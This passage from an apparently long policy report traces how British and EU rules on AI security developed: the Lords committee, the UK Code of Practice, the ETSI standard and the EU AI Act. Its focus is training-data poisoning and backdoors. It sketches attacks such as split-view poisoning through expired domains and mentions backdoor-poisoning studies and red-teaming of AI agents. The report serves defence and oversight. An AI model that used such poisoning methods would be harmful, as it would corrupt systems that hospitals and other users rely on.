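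Liability is the least settled of these matters. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the peers that in aviation, liability ultimately rests with the manufacturer unless the customer made a mistake, for example in maintenance. He did not think language models were directly comparable. The committee recommended a review by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

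A manufacturer should not be able to use a certificate to shift the blame to the laboratory. It would also be unfair to make the laboratory pay for every backdoor it misses, since no efficient test can detect some of them, and few laboratories could get insurance on those terms. It would be reasonable to hold a laboratory liable if it skipped tests it claimed to have done or concealed a failure.

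The AI Security Institute has the advantage of being a public body that does not depend on developers' fees, but it does depend on their goodwill for access. According to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the press notice for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report, developers deal with the institute voluntarily. The institute therefore has a reason to be tactful, because it could lose its access. The peers had a related worry that companies might gain too much influence over the institute and the department responsible for it, and they asked for stronger governance in both.

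### Evaluators inside the companies

Two days before the human rights report appeared, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Nation.Cymru's *Committee warns new AI Bill is needed to address human rights threats* reports that he proposed a three-part plan for developing AI at a more balanced rate, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the essay. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, from the news agency ANI (September 2026), says the first part is to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

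An evaluator who works inside a company could fix some of the weaknesses of annual tests. They could examine every new version instead of one in 52, and could see a new data source before the model trains on it. With access to the provenance records, they would also be well placed to notice that nobody had approved the source.

The arrangement also threatens the evaluators' independence. Evaluators who work in the same office as the engineers will need the company's cooperation every day, and may come to adopt the engineers' view of which risks are acceptable. The pledges bind only the companies that made them. A later chief executive could also withdraw them, which is why the peers objected to voluntary agreements in 2024.

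Much will depend on who can dismiss the evaluators and whether the evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes. METR's report on the OpenAI agents is mildly encouraging, because an outside organisation investigated a developer's failure and published embarrassing details. However, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack weeks earlier, so OpenAI could no longer keep it quiet.

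## What have governments and standards bodies done with this advice?

A British Government code of practice contains weaker versions of both of NCC Group's 2017 proposals. In it, the government expects developers to check and document their training data and recommends that they use independent testers. The code is voluntary, and there is little sign that NCC Group's evidence led to it.

It is hard to tell what influenced the code, because many organisations were giving similar advice by the 2020s. An official document is linked to the 2017 evidence if it cites NCC Group or answers a recommendation from the Lords committee. A similar proposal is not enough to show a link, since the idea could have come from another source.

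### Two replies to the Lords

In 2018 the Lords committee asked for a cyber security strategy that covered the risks of AI, and for research and guidance on protecting datasets against sabotage. The UK government answered in two sentences in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). It welcomed the request about the strategy and said that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would "consider this", but did not mention the research or guidance.

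This is a direct answer to a recommendation that drew on NCC Group's evidence, but ministers promised only to consider the matter. They also wrote of AI changing future threats and the solutions to them, which could easily refer to criminals using AI rather than to data tampering.

Elsewhere in the reply, ministers agreed with the committee that general AI regulation would be inappropriate at that stage. This made a general duty to validate AI products unlikely, although a regulator could still have required validation in its own sector. Ministers also promised that "data trusts", arrangements for organisations to share data under agreed rules, would prioritise keeping data safe. Controlling who sees the data does not stop a trust from passing on files that somebody poisoned before it received them.

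The peers later published a follow-up report, which the UK government answered in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The recommendations it answered concerned public trust, ethics, jobs, regulators, autonomous weapons and attracting researchers. None concerned data sabotage, which partly explains why the response did not address it. The response mentions cyber security only as one of the subjects in a £3 million training programme.

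The peers had also asked for a training course to teach regulators about AI, including the ethical and appropriate use of data. Ministers said that a working group would first consider what regulators needed. Such a course might have taught regulators to spot unfair datasets, but it probably would not have taught them to detect data poisoning.

### Guidelines from the security agencies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, published security principles for machine learning in 2022. In November 2023 it published guidelines for secure AI development with the American agency CISA, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them.

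The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which opened a consultation in May 2024, reproduces parts of the 2023 guidelines. Those guidelines advise anyone designing a system to consider the integrity and age of the training data, and the provenance of the data, the model and the tools. Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis told buyers to ask about much the same things in 2017, though these are fairly obvious questions for a security specialist to ask.

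The consultation document also mentions that Britain had led the writing of a report on "Data Supply Chain Security" at ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing. Its subject is even closer to what the peers had requested, which was guidance on protecting datasets. The Government presented the report as part of its work on international standards and did not connect it with the 2018 recommendation.

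### The research behind the code

The consultation document contained a draft code of practice based on the 2023 guidelines. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had also commissioned several studies. Its risk assessment found 22 examples of attacks on AI, of which only a few happened in real life and the rest were demonstrations. Queen's University Belfast analysed 415 sources on AI security and found that industry had produced only 28% of them. Mindgard, an AI security company, collected 45 different recommendations from 67 sources.

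The draft's bibliography lists publications by security agencies, standards bodies and companies such as Google and Microsoft. It includes an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, but nothing by NCC Group or the House of Lords. The draft resembles the 2017 evidence but does not cite it. NCC Group may have influenced the code indirectly, through one of the listed publications or in a meeting, but nothing in the bibliography suggests this.

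The survey is the most useful of the studies for judging whether checks should be compulsory. IFF Research asked about security at 350 businesses that used or were considering AI. Of these, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure. The survey also found that 39% did not expect AI companies to build in particular security features, and 33% were unsure.

The first result is less alarming than it looks, because a business without special practices for AI may still have good general security. The second is more troubling, because if 72% of customers have no clear expectations, a supplier gains little by spending money on vetting data or hiring outside testers. That supports the case for a legal duty, although the question was about security features in general.

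The UK government drew a milder conclusion. It hoped buyers would learn what to expect from a code and a standard, so that AI companies would start to compete on security. That could work for large customers with security staff, but a small hospital is unlikely to read a technical standard before buying anti-virus software, unless a hospital association does so on its behalf.

Officials also considered asking AI developers to fill in a form telling customers how they had secured the product. The form would have been similar to the system card that Powell and Oswald designed for intelligence agencies, but simpler. The Government dropped the idea because of the burden on companies and possible "liability concerns", and because it expected a code to do more to improve security. The liability concern is a point in favour of the form, because customers could hold a supplier to its written account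 of how it protected its data.

### From validating data to documenting it

The consultation received 123 responses, and the Government revised the draft before publishing the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. The Code uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, though both apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. The main changes compare with NCC Group's proposals as follows:

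| Subject | NCC Group, 2017 | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on data | Vet and sanitise data supply chains | Apply checks and sanitisation (required) | Apply checks and sanitisation (required) |
| Data from public sources | Take particular care with untrusted sources | Validate the data (required) and monitor its sources (recommended) | Document how the developer got it (required), with its source and date (recommended) |
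| Whether the product works | Consider compulsory third-party validation at intervals | Test that models perform as intended (required) | Monitor performance in use (recommended) |
| Outside testers | Use a third party for the validation | Have an independent evaluation where possible (recommended) | Use independent security testers (recommended) |

The provision closest to NCC Group's wording remained almost unchanged. Organisations "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs when designing the model", and repeat this when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Repeating the checks would have mattered in cases like Tay, where the attack came after release.

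However, the Code sets no minimum for the checks. A company that only removed duplicate files could claim to have complied. The glossary defines sanitisation as a process that removes malicious content, "ensuring data integrity and security", which is more than any filter described earlier can do.

The biggest change concerns public data. The draft required developers and those in charge of data to validate that public training data would not compromise "the integrity of their security protocols". This requirement was odd, because poisoned text usually corrupts the model rather than the company's security protocols. It was also nearly impossible to meet if it meant showing that the data was free of poison.

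In the final version, developers only have to record where any public data came from, how they obtained it and what they use it for. The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports this change without giving a specific reason. The Code itself comes close to giving one with its statement that the discovery of poisoned data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)", which is much the same as NCC Group's worry about the needle in the haystack.

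Replacing validation with documentation was sensible, because a developer can realistically keep a record and an outsider can check whether it exists. The Government's reason for dropping the recommendation to monitor public sources for changes is less clear. Split-view poisoning depends on such changes going unnoticed, and a company that collects data from a list of web addresses can check whether a domain has changed hands.

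### What the records would and wouldn't reveal

The Code recommends that the record include at least the source of the data and when the developer obtained it. For a web page, that means the address and the date and time.

Suppose somebody buys an expired domain on 1 March and fills it with poisoned pages, and a researcher exposes this in June. Developer A finds that it copied the site on 10 February, before the sale, so it can keep its copy in the training data. Developer B copied the site on 20 March, so it has to remove the pages and work out which models trained on them. Developer C kept no dates, so it can only guess whether it copied the site before or after the sale.

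The record helps only after someone reports the attack. It also doesn't identify who wrote what on a shared page. If an attacker left a comment on a newspaper's website, the record would contain the newspaper's address, and the developer would still have to find the comment. The newspaper may have deleted it by then, so the developer would also need to have saved a copy of the page.

A hash of each page would help the developer show that its copy hasn't changed since it was collected. The Code requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share, so that a hospital can check that nobody has altered a model on its way from the supplier. It has no similar requirement for training data.

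The duty to document may also not cover the malware company. It applies to data from "publicly available sources", and the company gets many of its files from threat-intelligence platforms. If a platform sells access to its feed, the company could argue that the data isn't publicly available, even though anyone can upload a file. The company would still have to check the files, and the Code recommends that it list the sources of all its training data. It would be better to apply the duty to document to any source that strangers can contribute to, whether or not the company pays for access.

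A buyer may not see any of this documentation, because the Code says only that developers "should" make it available to the organisations that run their systems. The UK government said it chose "should" because some developers might find this complicated. That weakens what is, for a hospital, the most useful part of the Code, because the hospital cannot check documentation it has not been given.

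### Who has to do what

The Code divides responsibility among several groups. One organisation can belong to more than one of them, as the malware company does:

| Group | In the malware example | Some of its duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, who create or adapt a system | The company that makes the detector | Check the data, document public data, test the product before release |
| Data custodians, who control permissions for data and its integrity | The company, and probably the platforms that supply its files | Keep an inventory, protect the data, check what they have access to |
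| System operators, who put a system to use in their own infrastructure | The hospital | Examine the supplier, test the product before using it |
| End-users | The hospital's staff | Protect sensitive data against unauthorised access |

This is clearer than NCC Group's 2017 proposal, which seemed to assign the vetting to AI applications themselves. The platforms are especially well placed to help because they are the first to receive files from strangers. Treating them as custodians would make them share the work of checking.

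As a system operator, the hospital has to assess any outside provider it works with, and the Code recommends that it make sure the provider follows the Code too. It also has to test a system before using it, with the developer's help, and repeat evaluations on any released model it intends to use. Few hospitals could test and evaluate a malware detector without hiring someone.

The Code probably also does not cover companies that sell AI models or components but neither develop nor deploy them, although the Government expects these companies to follow its separate codes on software and cyber governance. A hospital that buys from one of them would have to rely on the developer for answers about training data, and it may have no contract with that developer.

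### Independent testing becomes a recommendation

Organisations "should use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". This recommendation is firmer than the one in the draft, which called for an independent evaluation only "where possible". But the draft also recommended simulating attacks and required developers to test that their models perform as intended. The Government removed both provisions because some respondents found the testing provisions too detailed and because there was no agreed international framework for simulated attacks.

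The Code's omission of a performance requirement is more surprising, because NCC Group wanted outside validation mainly to find out whether security products were effective. The Code requires security testing, which could show that an attacker cannot easily steal or manipulate the detector without showing the hospital how much malware it misses. A thorough tester would probably measure that too, but the Code doesn't require it.

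It also does not define "independent" or specify how much access the validator should have. A laboratory would meet the recommendation by running a few thousand files through the detector, even if it never inspected the model or the training data.

The Code is also loose about when to repeat tests. Developers should treat major updates as new versions and repeat the security tests, but the malware company could reasonably call its weekly retraining routine maintenance and go a year without a new outside test. It would still have to repeat its data checks if it was learning continuously from customers' files.

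John Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the Government commissioned, offers organisations practical help. He works through several kinds of project, including a hospital chatbot and a company that adapts an open model to detect fraud. The fraud example is the closest to the malware detector, because the company trains somebody else's model further on extra data. He explains that "regularly" in the guide could mean anything from continuously for high risks to annually for low ones. He does not cover how to verify compliance, which he expects standards bodies and the assurance industry to settle.

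### Why the Code is voluntary

The Government cited the level of support for its plan as a reason not to make the Code compulsory. Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question, 80% agreed with a voluntary code that would become a global standard. Support for each of the draft's twelve principles was between 83% and 90%, and was lowest for the one on supply chains.

These figures are good evidence that respondents found a voluntary code acceptable, but not that they thought it was the best option or opposed mandatory requirements. The question described a voluntary code and asked whether they agreed, so someone who wanted a law later could still say yes. Some respondents did want requirements in the future, and others wanted them immediately. Many responses also came from trade and membership bodies, whose members would have to do much of the work.

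The obvious objection to a law was its cost. Of 65 organisations that answered a question about this, 62% expected the requirements to affect them financially or in other ways, but very few gave figures. The UK government replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. This may well be true for a company that suffers an attack, but without estimates of the cost of compliance or the chance of an attack, nobody can say whether it is true for companies in general.

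Respondents also suggested creating a certification scheme and using public purchasing to promote the Code. The Government had already said that industry should lead any certification scheme and that countries should first agree on what it would certify. The Government was discussing purchasing with colleagues. Purchasing seems more promising for hospitals, since a public buyer can make the Code a condition of a contract without waiting for a new law.

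Ministers promised separate legislation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and planned to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis. More than a year and a half later, the institute, since renamed, still had no statutory powers.

### From the Code to a European standard

The Government took the Code to ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. ETSI published the first version that April, less than three months after the Code, as technical specification TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

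ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) followed in December as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January and named data poisoning among the threats it covers. Like the Code, it has 13 principles for five stages of a system's life, from design to disposal. National standards bodies approved it, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*.

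The trade association techUK describes the standard as building on the 2023 guidelines and the British Code. Each of these later texts refers to its predecessor, but there is no documented link between the 2023 guidelines and what witnesses told the Lords six years earlier.

A European Standard usually isn't legally binding, but it can gain legal weight when EU legislation refers to it, for example by letting a company use the standard to show that it has met a legal duty. Estonia's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard, which has been valid there since 31 December 2025, lists no related directive or regulation. A customer can still require a supplier to comply with the standard by writing it into their contract.

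ETSI is also producing TS 104 216, a specification for assessing whether an organisation conforms to the standard. Until it is ready, two laboratories could examine the same company and reach different conclusions. One might accept a written policy on checking data, while the other asks to see which files the company rejected last month. The specification could make such judgements more consistent, but a company could follow the required procedures, pass, and still have poisoned data.

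The British government promised to update its Code (UK government, 2025) to match the ETSI standard, but the Code's page records no change since publication.

### The minister's answer of June 2026

In May 2026 the Government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it had assessed the risks that data poisoning, model manipulation and compromised software supply chains posed to AI systems developed in Britain, and whether it would publish guidance. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied on 10 June in *Artificial Intelligence*.

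Narayan wrote that the AI Security Institute had run "a large study on backdoor data poisoning", presumably the 250-document experiment. The minister also mentioned a very large exercise in attacking AI agents that had found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in sectors including finance and healthcare.

Neither study answers the question about British systems. The 250-document experiment doesn't show how many British companies train on data from strangers or how well they check it. The exercise with agents shows that attackers can make finished systems misbehave, but Narayan's answer doesn't connect those vulnerabilities with poisoned data. Narayan never directly said whether the department had made the assessment.

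Narayan replied more fully on guidance, listing the Code, the European Standard, the implementation guide and the unfinished specification for assessing conformity. The Government had also completed pilot training workshops, some for small businesses, and published a survey of how British organisations adopt and secure AI. It was using the findings to decide whether more guidance was needed. For now, Narayan said, small and medium-sized companies "should consider this standard" when they adopt AI tools.

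This answer was much better than the one the Lords received in 2018. The Government could point to its own institute's research on deliberately poisoned data and to published guidance that names the problem, which is roughly what the peers had asked for. The answer is evidence that the Government eventually did the work, but it mentions neither the committee nor its witnesses, so it isn't evidence that the peers persuaded the Government to do it.

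### Binding law in the European Union

The European Union has gone further and put some of these duties into law in its AI Act. Sotiropoulos lists the Act among the references for his guide, and he worded his fraud example so that it would not fall under the Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of certain products. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage where their training data comes from and how they collect, label and clean it. They must also look for bias and make the data as free of errors as they reasonably can. An examiner could use these duties to ask for provenance records, but the article is mainly about quality and fairness, and planted files with correct labels might pass every test it suggests.

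Article 15 requires the finished system to be accurate, robust and secure. It names data poisoning and calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to it. This is the closest thing in the Act to NCC Group's first proposal. Requiring measures is wiser than requiring a system free from poisoning, because no supplier could prove that a system met that standard.

As adopted, the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own systems. An outside body must take part in some cases, including for many medical devices that already need outside examination. An AI tool that reads cancer scans could therefore need a third-party check of both its data management and its performance. The malware detector probably would not, even in a hospital. According to the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cyber security don't count as safety components of critical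 infrastructure. The strictest rules therefore probably won't apply to the products that worried NCC Group most in 2017.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A hospital might learn from this summary that a model was trained on public web pages, but not whether the developer had used a particular poisoned page. Checking that would take a detailed record of addresses and dates, which the British Code recommends but no British law requires.
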